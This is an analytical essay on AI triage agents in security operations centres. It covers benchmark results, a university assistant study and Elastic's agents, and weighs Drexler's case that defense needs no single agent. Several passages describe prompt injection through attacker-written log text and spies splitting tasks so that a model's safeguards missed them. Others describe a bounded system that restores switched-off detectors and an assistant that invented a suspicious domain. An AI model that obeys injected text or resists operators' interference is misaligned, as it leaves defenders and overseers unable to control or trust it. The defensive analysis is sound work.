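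The detailed results don't support crediting the fall from 40.4% to 3.1% to the debate between the agents. Every investigation ended after one round. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so the Strategist had already recognized every attack that AIDA caught. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, with less than a fifth of the computing. It escalated five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system.

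The improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come mainly from the Strategist's instructions, which tell it to treat an empty search as inconclusive. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it on this network. The separate review reduced false alarms, though only the Judge made a statistically clear difference. When the Adversary made the final decision, wrong escalations rose from one to nine, much as they had with self-refine.

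### How far the results carry

The alerts in the main test had little variety. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses. Two detection rules about web server errors produced all but five of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have done better than AIDA, missing only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody could have written this program without knowing the answers, and on a busy public website the same rules would also match harmless errors. But its result shows that a score near 97% on these alerts is weak evidence of performance in a real SOC.

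Many SOCs would also want their analysts to close such alerts, since a failed scan often requires no response. An agent that closes one web server error as routine scanning is wrong under the benchmark's rules, but not obviously wrong to a busy SOC. Missing 40% of 225 alerts from one intruder also leaves 134 chances to notice the intruder. Alerts about later stages of the attack matter more, but there were too few to learn much from. AIDA missed one of the two alerts about the intruder gaining higher privileges.

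Attacks made up 18% of the alerts, far more than in practice. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, 14,000 harmless alerts a day would lead to about 160 needless escalations daily. NCSA had 11 successful attacks in five years.

In a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless alerts. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address the intruder had visited only once and found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed to close the alert. Neither can run its own searches, so both depend on the Strategist to find enough evidence for them to disagree about.

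GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of agents at the end of 2026. AIDA did equally well with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, but badly with some larger models, so the choice of model matters and size is a poor guide to it. The comparisons between methods on the same alerts will probably stay relevant longer. The harm from self-review might shrink with better models, but a SOC that buys an agent could easily test for it.

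### Other tests give the agent more help

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks for junior analysts. Some of the researchers work for Canada's defense research agency. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 135 alerts to classify as true or false and 25 incidents to investigate, guided by 229 questions. The incidents come from websites that train human analysts. They include ransomware, phishing and compromised servers, a much wider range than in ALERT-BENCH.

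The training sites' questions revealed too much. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that there was a scan. The researchers therefore changed such questions to ask whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, where it came from. They also replaced company names and file names that a model might have associated with published solutions.

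Jajodia and colleagues found steady progress over 18 months. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did significantly better than earlier models, especially on the complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement. To check whether the models had memorized answers, the researchers also tested them on exercises that appeared after their training ended.

These benchmarks differ most in how much of the search they leave to the agent. SIABench gives the agent the right recording to examine. ExCyTIn-Bench lets the agent search the logs but gives it a question to answer. ALERT-BENCH supplies only the alert, which is closest to what a tier 1 analyst gets. An agent that scores well on SIABench could therefore still make the mistake that was common in ALERT-BENCH, which was to look in the wrong place and conclude that nothing had happened.

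The agents in the LEGION simulation, which used newer models, found most of an attack's traces but also reported many unrelated ones, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH reported too little. The two results don't conflict, because LEGION's agents had to investigate whole attacks, but a SOC can't assume that an agent thorough in one setting will be thorough in the other.

### An assistant for student analysts

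Benchmarks can't show what people do with an agent's work, but a study by Banstola and colleagues, who joined a university SOC, gives some idea. During the last four months of the study, six experienced student analysts could use the researchers' AI assistant on live tickets. It was a ReAct agent with read-only tools, running on a small open model inside the university so that no sensitive data left the network. The researchers examined 108 tickets, 100 of them from three analysts.

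In the first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant. It gave them correct information from the lookup services as text, but they couldn't tell whether the model had made it up, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each service's web page, which the model could not fake. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

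Analysts reused some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their closing reports. They agreed with its verdict in 67% of cases and kept its recommended action in 69%. In the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommendation and filed the report with no action. They usually kept the evidence in those reports nearly word for word, so they trusted the assistant's findings more than its verdicts and recommendations.

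The assistant rated alerts too severely for this network. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the rule that kept matching students' tunnels. In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant labeled the alert malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. Banstola and colleagues judged one of the seven a clear error by the assistant, which had mistaken malware mentioned in a rule's documentation for malware on the machine. They considered the other six ambiguous.

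If the assistant had been able to act on its own recommendations, it would have taken action in dozens of cases where an experienced analyst saw no need. This supports making it read-only, but it doesn't show that the analysts were right, because nobody independently checked the tickets. The analysts had also read the assistant's draft before deciding, so when they agreed with it, their agreement is only weak evidence that the draft was accurate.

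The estimated 30% to 50% saving in time per ticket is even less certain. It covers only the three heaviest users and compares their recorded times with their own guesses of how long tickets would take without the assistant. One user closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, against a guess of 15. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes they had guessed for a routine ticket, though the recorded times include interruptions. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. The researchers were evaluating an assistant they had built, although they based the results on stored records and reported its failures.

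In one of those failures, the assistant invented a web domain and listed it as suspicious, although it was in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the domain had come from. Analysts may become less vigilant as they come to rely on the assistant. Toward the end of the study, one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Elastic's account of its own SOC

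Elastic reports that the accuracy of the verdicts from AI agents in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92%. At 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than handling the case themselves.

Elastic kept the same model but gave the agents three kinds of information that an analyst there would know or could find out: the rule author's guide to investigating its alerts; staff data, such as whether a user had joined in the past 90 days or was about to leave; and how and why analysts had closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. This fits the university's experience, where the assistant went wrong mainly because it lacked local knowledge.

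But "correct" here means that the AI's verdict matched the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. There are several ways for that number to rise without the agents getting better at finding intruders:

- Elastic tells the agents to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth, so they will learn the analysts' mistakes too. If everyone at the SOC believes that a certain kind of alert is never interesting, the agents will soon agree.
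- Analysts see the AI's verdict before they decide, and a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct" lets them accept it with one click. Disagreeing takes more work.
- Most cases are harmless. Elastic gives the example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts. An agent that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time on that rule and would never catch an attack.

The rise from 60% is so large that the agents must have learned something, and analysts clearly find the summaries more useful. A better measure would be the share of planted attacks the agents recognize, or how often they agree with analysts who haven't seen their answers.

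Elastic has since let AI close 12% of cases without a person, according to Musquez, an automation engineer at the company who also wrote the account of the 92%. Musquez broke down the agents' accuracy by confidence level, which is a sensible way to choose which cases to close this way. In the chain that Elastic describes, queries and the triage agent close many alerts before a case exists, so software probably closes much more than 12% of alerts by itself. Elastic sells the products it describes, and calls its own SOC its first and most demanding customer.

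### Reading what attackers write

Much of the text in a SOC's logs comes from whoever is being investigated. Intruders choose their file names, write the comments in their scripts and compose the emails they send. A language model reads this text together with its instructions and has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. Prompt injection is an attempt to exploit this weakness.

The script on the clerk's laptop could contain a comment saying that the IT department approved it for a test, which might mislead a person as well as an AI agent. But an intruder who knows which model the company uses can privately test different wordings until one works, then use it against every customer with the same product.

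How much harm hostile text can do depends on the system's design. It can make a classifier assign the wrong label. It could lead an autonomous investigator to search in the wrong places or copy confidential data into its report, and an agent with the power to act might isolate the wrong machine. The attackers recorded in ALERT-BENCH presumably didn't expect an AI to read the logs, so the ALERT-BENCH results don't measure this risk.

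Elastic lists prompt injection among the reasons to use plain queries wherever possible. In the newer version of its system, the agent that looks for patterns in past cases has no tools. This prevents injected text from tricking the agent into running a search, but Elastic overstates the protection when it says this ensures that injected text cannot override the agent's behavior. The agent still reads the text and writes a report for the next agent, which does have tools. The pattern-finding agent also reads comments from earlier cases, including AI summaries, so a false statement from one case could influence another weeks later.

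A firmer protection is to base some decisions on records the intruder can't write to. A comment saying that a script is approved should carry no weight unless the script is on the company's own list of approved scripts. The manufacturer's playbook already does this when it compares a script with the approved sales template.

### One agent or several

Elastic has run both a single agent and a set of specialized agents, and Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* compares them. The single agent could load any of 14 sets of instructions, called skills, for different kinds of investigation. Each specialized agent had instructions for one subject written into its prompt. Investigating a Windows alert cost $3.42 with the single agent and $0.69 with the specialized agents.

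In a closer comparison, Jewitt gave the same four Mac alerts to the specialized Mac agent and to the single agent:

| | Specialized agent | Single agent with 14 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $0.23 | $1.65 |
| Average time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Calls to the language model | 4 | 12 |
| Traced which program had started which | 4 of 4 alerts | 2 of 4 alerts |

The single agent used more than half of its calls to decide what to do next, and every call reprocessed the whole conversation. It also followed different steps each time.

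Jewitt acknowledges that four alerts are very few, and the test didn't measure whether the verdicts were right. It is also weaker evidence about teamwork than it seems, because on the Mac alerts both sides were single agents, one with a written procedure and the other having to choose one. The manufacturer could get most of the saving by giving one agent a fixed procedure for each common type of alert. Jewitt recommends the flexible agent when an analyst is directing the investigation, for example if a search that began on a Mac leads to a suspicious login elsewhere.

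D3 Security argues for a single investigator because no context is lost between agents. Fixed chains do have this weakness. To save time, Elastic's Mac agent stops tracing when it reaches certain busy programs, including Terminal and Python, and an intruder could easily work through either. The final agent can't recover the earlier activity because it can't search or send the case back. AIDA handles this better in principle because its Judge can trigger another round, though with GPT-4.1 it never did. A single investigator can keep looking, but the ALERT-BENCH results suggest that it may not, and that after enough empty searches it may treat its failure to find anything as proof that nothing is wrong.

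The evidence for dividing the work is strongest for error checking. Agents that reviewed their own decisions made them worse overall, while AIDA's separate Judge overturned 31 wrong proposals and no right ones. Elastic has its specialists report facts without a verdict so that one agent's interpretation doesn't bias the final decision. But a separate reviewer that sees only the evidence the first agent collected will also miss whatever that agent overlooked. ProvAgent's four agents reinforced each other's errors when they had no harmless examples for comparison.

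A single investigator also needs permission to read everything that any investigation might require, including mail, cloud accounts and login records. In a chain, the Mac agent needs only data from Macs, so hostile text in a Mac log could do less harm. Elastic's published prompt tells the Mac agent not to use any other data, but an agent that has fallen for an injected instruction might ignore that, so the account it uses should be unable to read anything else. In either design, permission to isolate a laptop can likewise be given to a tested playbook with its own checks instead of to an agent.

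Either design can keep a full record of its searches, and the university's assistant did so with one agent. A fixed chain has an advantage in an audit because the auditor knows what the record should contain. If the Mac agent's report lacks the list of which program started which, something went wrong. The single agent skipped that step for two of the four alerts, which its instructions allowed.

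## The argument that defense needs no agent, and the objections to it

Even a single investigator, which chooses its own lookups, keeps no aim after it closes a case. This suggests an argument about much more capable AI:

1. Organizations already divide most of the work of defending a network into narrow tasks.
2. A component with no aim that outlasts its task can do each of them.
3. The components together still defend the network.
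4. All this will stay true when much more capable AI does the tasks.

If bounded components can do the work of defense, strong AI defense doesn't have to be one agent with a lasting goal of its own. A product called an "AI triage agent" is software that chooses its next step. An agent in the sense used here also has its own goal in the world and continually picks whatever actions best serve it.

The conclusion is only about what is possible. People might still build the single agent, and it might defend better.

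### Drexler's case for services

The first three premises rest on how SOCs work, but the fourth needs other support, some of which Drexler provides. He argues that a component can be perfectly consistent and still pursue only a narrow goal, such as the quality of the translation in front of it, and that a system made of consistent components need not be consistent as a whole. He was replying to the many writers who had assumed that a very capable system would act as if it had a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how desirable it is.

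The manufacturer's warehouse server can illustrate this. Suppose three departments vote on what to do about an intruder there:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Disconnect | Restrict to packing lists | Watch |
| Operations | Restrict to packing lists | Watch | Disconnect |
| Lawyers | Watch | Disconnect | Restrict to packing lists |

Two of the three departments prefer disconnecting to restricting, two prefer restricting to watching, and two prefer watching to disconnecting. Each department has a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function describes them. That may reassure someone who fears a single-minded AI, but it doesn't help a company with an intruder on its server. The company avoids the cycle by letting one person decide.

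Planning an intruder's removal could be divided among several components, even though planning might seem to need an agent more than other tasks do. Drexler argues that engineering design similarly consists of subtasks that don't resemble the work of an agent. For an intrusion, one component could list the known footholds, another could propose an order for removing them, a third could estimate the disruption, and a fourth could look for a way back in that the plan has missed. The commander would then pick a plan.

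Drexler also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions, such as whether to isolate a laptop, often have to be made quickly, which is a good reason to automate them. In strategy, the quality of the decision matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options to a person. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategy.

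The most ambitious claim is that hostile AI agents need not threaten a world that has prepared for them. If people build strong security services before such agents exist, no such agent can oppose the preparation, and the defenders can start with very large advantages in intelligence, planning and equipment. Drexler acknowledges that this analysis is brief and leaves some of the questions it raises unexplored.

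In 2023, after the arrival of large language models, Drexler thought the general picture still held. But he had expected a specialized system for each service, and it turned out that a single model could provide many of them. He conceded that general agents might therefore be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still preferred an approach he called open agency, in which people delegate parts of a task to separate models and keep the important choices. AIDA, the triage system with a separate challenger and judge, has a similar structure, except that a model makes the final decision.

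### People supply the aims

The incident commander and threat hunters are a problem for the second premise, because the commander's aim lasts until the intruder is gone and the hunters' aim never quite ends. A critic can say that a SOC consists of bounded tools used by human agents, so it can't show that defense works without an agent.

The objection is right about SOCs. When staff at Ireland's health service scanned two servers and went no further, no software continued the investigation. But the conclusion is about AI, and the services Drexler describes have human clients. The objection therefore adds a condition to the conclusion. AI needs no lasting aim of its own as long as people have one, and have enough time and understanding to direct the AI.

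That condition may become harder to meet, because a commander whose AI runs most of an investigation may know little beyond the AI's summaries. Drexler warns that competition may favor systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". The university's student analysts did reject many of their assistant's recommendations, but they knew the network well and had done the same work by hand.

A company could also try to divide the commander's job. It could keep a running case file and start a fresh AI component every hour, which would read the file, name the most useful next question and stop. The file and the timer would keep the investigation going, even though no component had a lasting aim. This might work worse than a good commander, because a commander also has suspicions too vague to write down. If it worked well, a critic could fairly ask whether the system as a whole was an agent.

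### An opponent who looks for the gaps

Attackers choose where to attack, and a defense divided among components is weak where one component's task ends and another's begins. The intruder who had the purchasing manager's password got through such a gap, even though the provider and the manufacturer both kept to their contract.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in its tests, one AI model used the progress another model had already made in an attack, which saved time and money. So a defender who closes a ticket after removing only half of an intrusion may leave an easier way in for another attacker.

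Drexler wrote that unintended, harmful interactions between services would probably be routine, and that researchers would know them from experience. But experience with accidents does little to prepare defenders for an opponent who is looking for an interaction that nobody has seen.

A better reply is that a single agent has weak points too, and an attacker who fools it may have fooled the whole defense. Separate components can catch each other's mistakes if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three components each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each component's misses come from a shared weakness, such as a flaw in the language model they all run on, at least 5% of attacks get past all three, which is at least 50 times as many. That share would rise if an attacker discovered the weakness and kept exploiting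 it.

Looking for gaps can also be a bounded task. The manufacturer could give an AI system two days and a copy of its network, and ask it to get from a clerk's laptop to the warehouse server without raising an alert. But someone has to keep ordering such tests and fix the gaps they reveal.

### Whether competition favors agents

In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen made a well-known case against relying on "tool AI", which only answers questions or gives advice. Branwen argued that AI that chooses its own actions would outcompete tool AI because it doesn't have to wait for people and can become more intelligent by choosing what to compute and which data to learn from. By this argument, defenders who insisted on tools would lose to attackers who didn't.

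Evidence from security operations centers partly supports the objection that defense needs agents. Agents that chose their own lookups beat fixed playbooks in the LEGION simulation. But more freedom isn't always better, since the simplest of the five common methods in ALERT-BENCH missed the fewest attacks.

The four tests of boundedness also separate properties that Branwen's argument combines. Freedom to choose evidence often helps, and freedom to act helps when waiting for approval would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Neither benefit is a reason for a component to keep an aim after the case is closed. Remembering old cases also helps, as it did for the analysts who recognized a hostile address, but a component that starts afresh each time can look up those cases in a case file.

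Attackers may soon have something much closer to an agent. A model qualifies for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6.2 Astra has that rating. Defenders need comparable skill to keep up, but they don't necessarily need a system of the same design.

Defenders also work under limits that attackers don't have. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning by David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defense a political one. Replacing all of the manufacturer's SOC components with one agent would not speed up the decision to disconnect the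 warehouse server unless the company also stopped requiring the head of operations to approve it.

Branwen's argument is stronger as a prediction of what people will build than as proof of what defense requires. Drexler made much the same prediction in 2023. If both are right, it may be possible to defend a network without an agent, but many companies will use one anyway.

### Whether the whole becomes an agent

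Suppose the manufacturer automates everything. One component proposes hunts, others investigate, a playbook contains any intrusion they find, another component writes new rules, and a timer restarts the cycle every morning. Each part is bounded, but together they would pursue intruders for years. If a technician switched off a detector, the component that checks for missing logs might trigger a playbook that switches it back on. From the outside, this would look a lot like an agent that resists interference.

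Narrow tasks also reveal little about the purpose of the whole operation. The spies who used Claude in 2025 relied on this when they split their break-ins into small tasks that looked legitimate.

Drexler leaves the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior to further study, but he does distinguish a system that tends in some direction from an agent with a will. A timer keeps the manufacturer's cycle going. An administrator can find and stop it, and none of the components has a reason to protect it. This answer is weaker if the components write each other's instructions, because the aim could then persist in messages that nobody reads. In ProvAgent, for example, the Leader sends the other components to look for missing steps.

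A company can apply the four tests to the whole system as well as to its parts. It could also switch off one component during an exercise and check whether the others restore it or work around it without a person's approval. If they do, the system is closer to an agent than its design suggests.

### What a fast attacker does to human approval

Drexler's division between tactics and strategy depends on attacks leaving people enough time for strategy. Some recent evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. Unlike in an earlier test, AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

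Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The times look different beside those of defenders:

| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two analysts investigate an alert in turn, with no queue | 0.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run | 5.3 |
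| GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | 15.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra's median run | 42.6 |
| The manufacturer answers its provider's weekend ticket | 55 |
| Capita isolates a laptop | 58 |

So a person would have had time to approve containment during any of these runs, if an early alert had reached someone who was awake. A company that leaves such decisions until Monday could lose its whole network over the weekend. The figures don't show how soon the models reached a second machine, which takes criminal intruders about half an hour on average. They therefore don't justify making software wait for approval before it isolates a laptop.

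The low cost may be a bigger problem for human approval than the speed. An attacker could launch a hundred median runs in one night for $16,800. If each led to three requests for approval, and a person spent five minutes on each request, answering them all would take 25 hours. People can prepare for this by approving rules instead of single actions, for example that during a large attack software may disconnect any server except three chosen by the head of operations. Software can also reduce the number of requests, since AIDA could investigate about 1,500 alerts for the price of one median run.

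Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the test network had automatic security controls but no team watching it or responding. The test therefore doesn't show whether defenders would have noticed the models, or how much longer the models would have taken if they had needed to hide. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users.

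A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about what an intruder can do once inside, which is when most of a SOC's work begins. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

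The test also can't show which kind of defense would do better. To find out, researchers would have to set the same attacker against a team of bounded components and then against a single defending agent, giving both defenses the same model and permissions. RAND recommends that tests include active defenders, which is the first requirement for such a comparison.

### How far preparation replaces pursuit

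Drexler's prepared world depends more on security built in advance than on chasing intruders. That reliance would help the argument, because the incident commander and the threat hunter are the least bounded roles in a SOC, and a company with fewer intrusions needs them less. Closing a security hole also stops both spies and ransomware gangs, so defenders don't have to work out which of them would have attacked.

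Much defensive work can be divided into bounded tasks. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The models found several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users, and AISI fixed them. The task had a clear scope and end, and required no theory about who might attack.

Software makers are doing the same on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. AI also helps attackers, but so far mostly to find old mistakes faster. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said in late November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September and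 that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Ordinary prevention could therefore still stop many of these attacks.

It has limits, however. Two models took over Zero Energy even though it followed many recommended practices. Some targets are harder to compromise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. Most companies can't replace their systems with ones that strong, at least not quickly.

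Preparation also takes time, and Drexler assumes defenders will have enough of it before dangerous agents appear. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. It warned that this gap might not hold for the newest advances. A software company can fix a lot in four months, but a factory that updates its packing line only during its August shutdown may not be able to fix anything there in that time.

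Some protections also conflict. After the AISI test, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is good advice against most attackers, but the malicious code at 3CX and SolarWinds arrived in official updates, and installing updates within hours leaves little time for someone else to discover such code first. Prevention also does little to stop an employee from misusing a genuine account.

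Defenders still need some idea of what attackers want, because they can't protect everything. Forming that idea is easier than working out what one intruder wants during an incident. A company can ask once a year what a spy or a gang would want from it, and the answer should stay valid for a while. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals, although it will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient.

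Preparation can even make a particular intruder's purpose matter less. In the WH-07 example, watching for a week saved $60,000 on average, but the commander had to expel the intruder because a saboteur or a gang had a 20% chance of doing $2 million of damage. Suppose the manufacturer had tested its backups and separated the packing line from the rest of the network, so that an attack would do only $200,000 of damage. The average cost of watching a saboteur or a gang would fall to $40,000. Watching a spy cost $10,000. Both are less than the $60,000 saved, so the commander could watch for a week whoever the intruder was.

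Backups don't protect against theft, though. If the server also held designs that a spy could copy that week, and their theft would cost $100,000, watching would make sense only if the commander was at least two-thirds sure that the intruder was not a spy.
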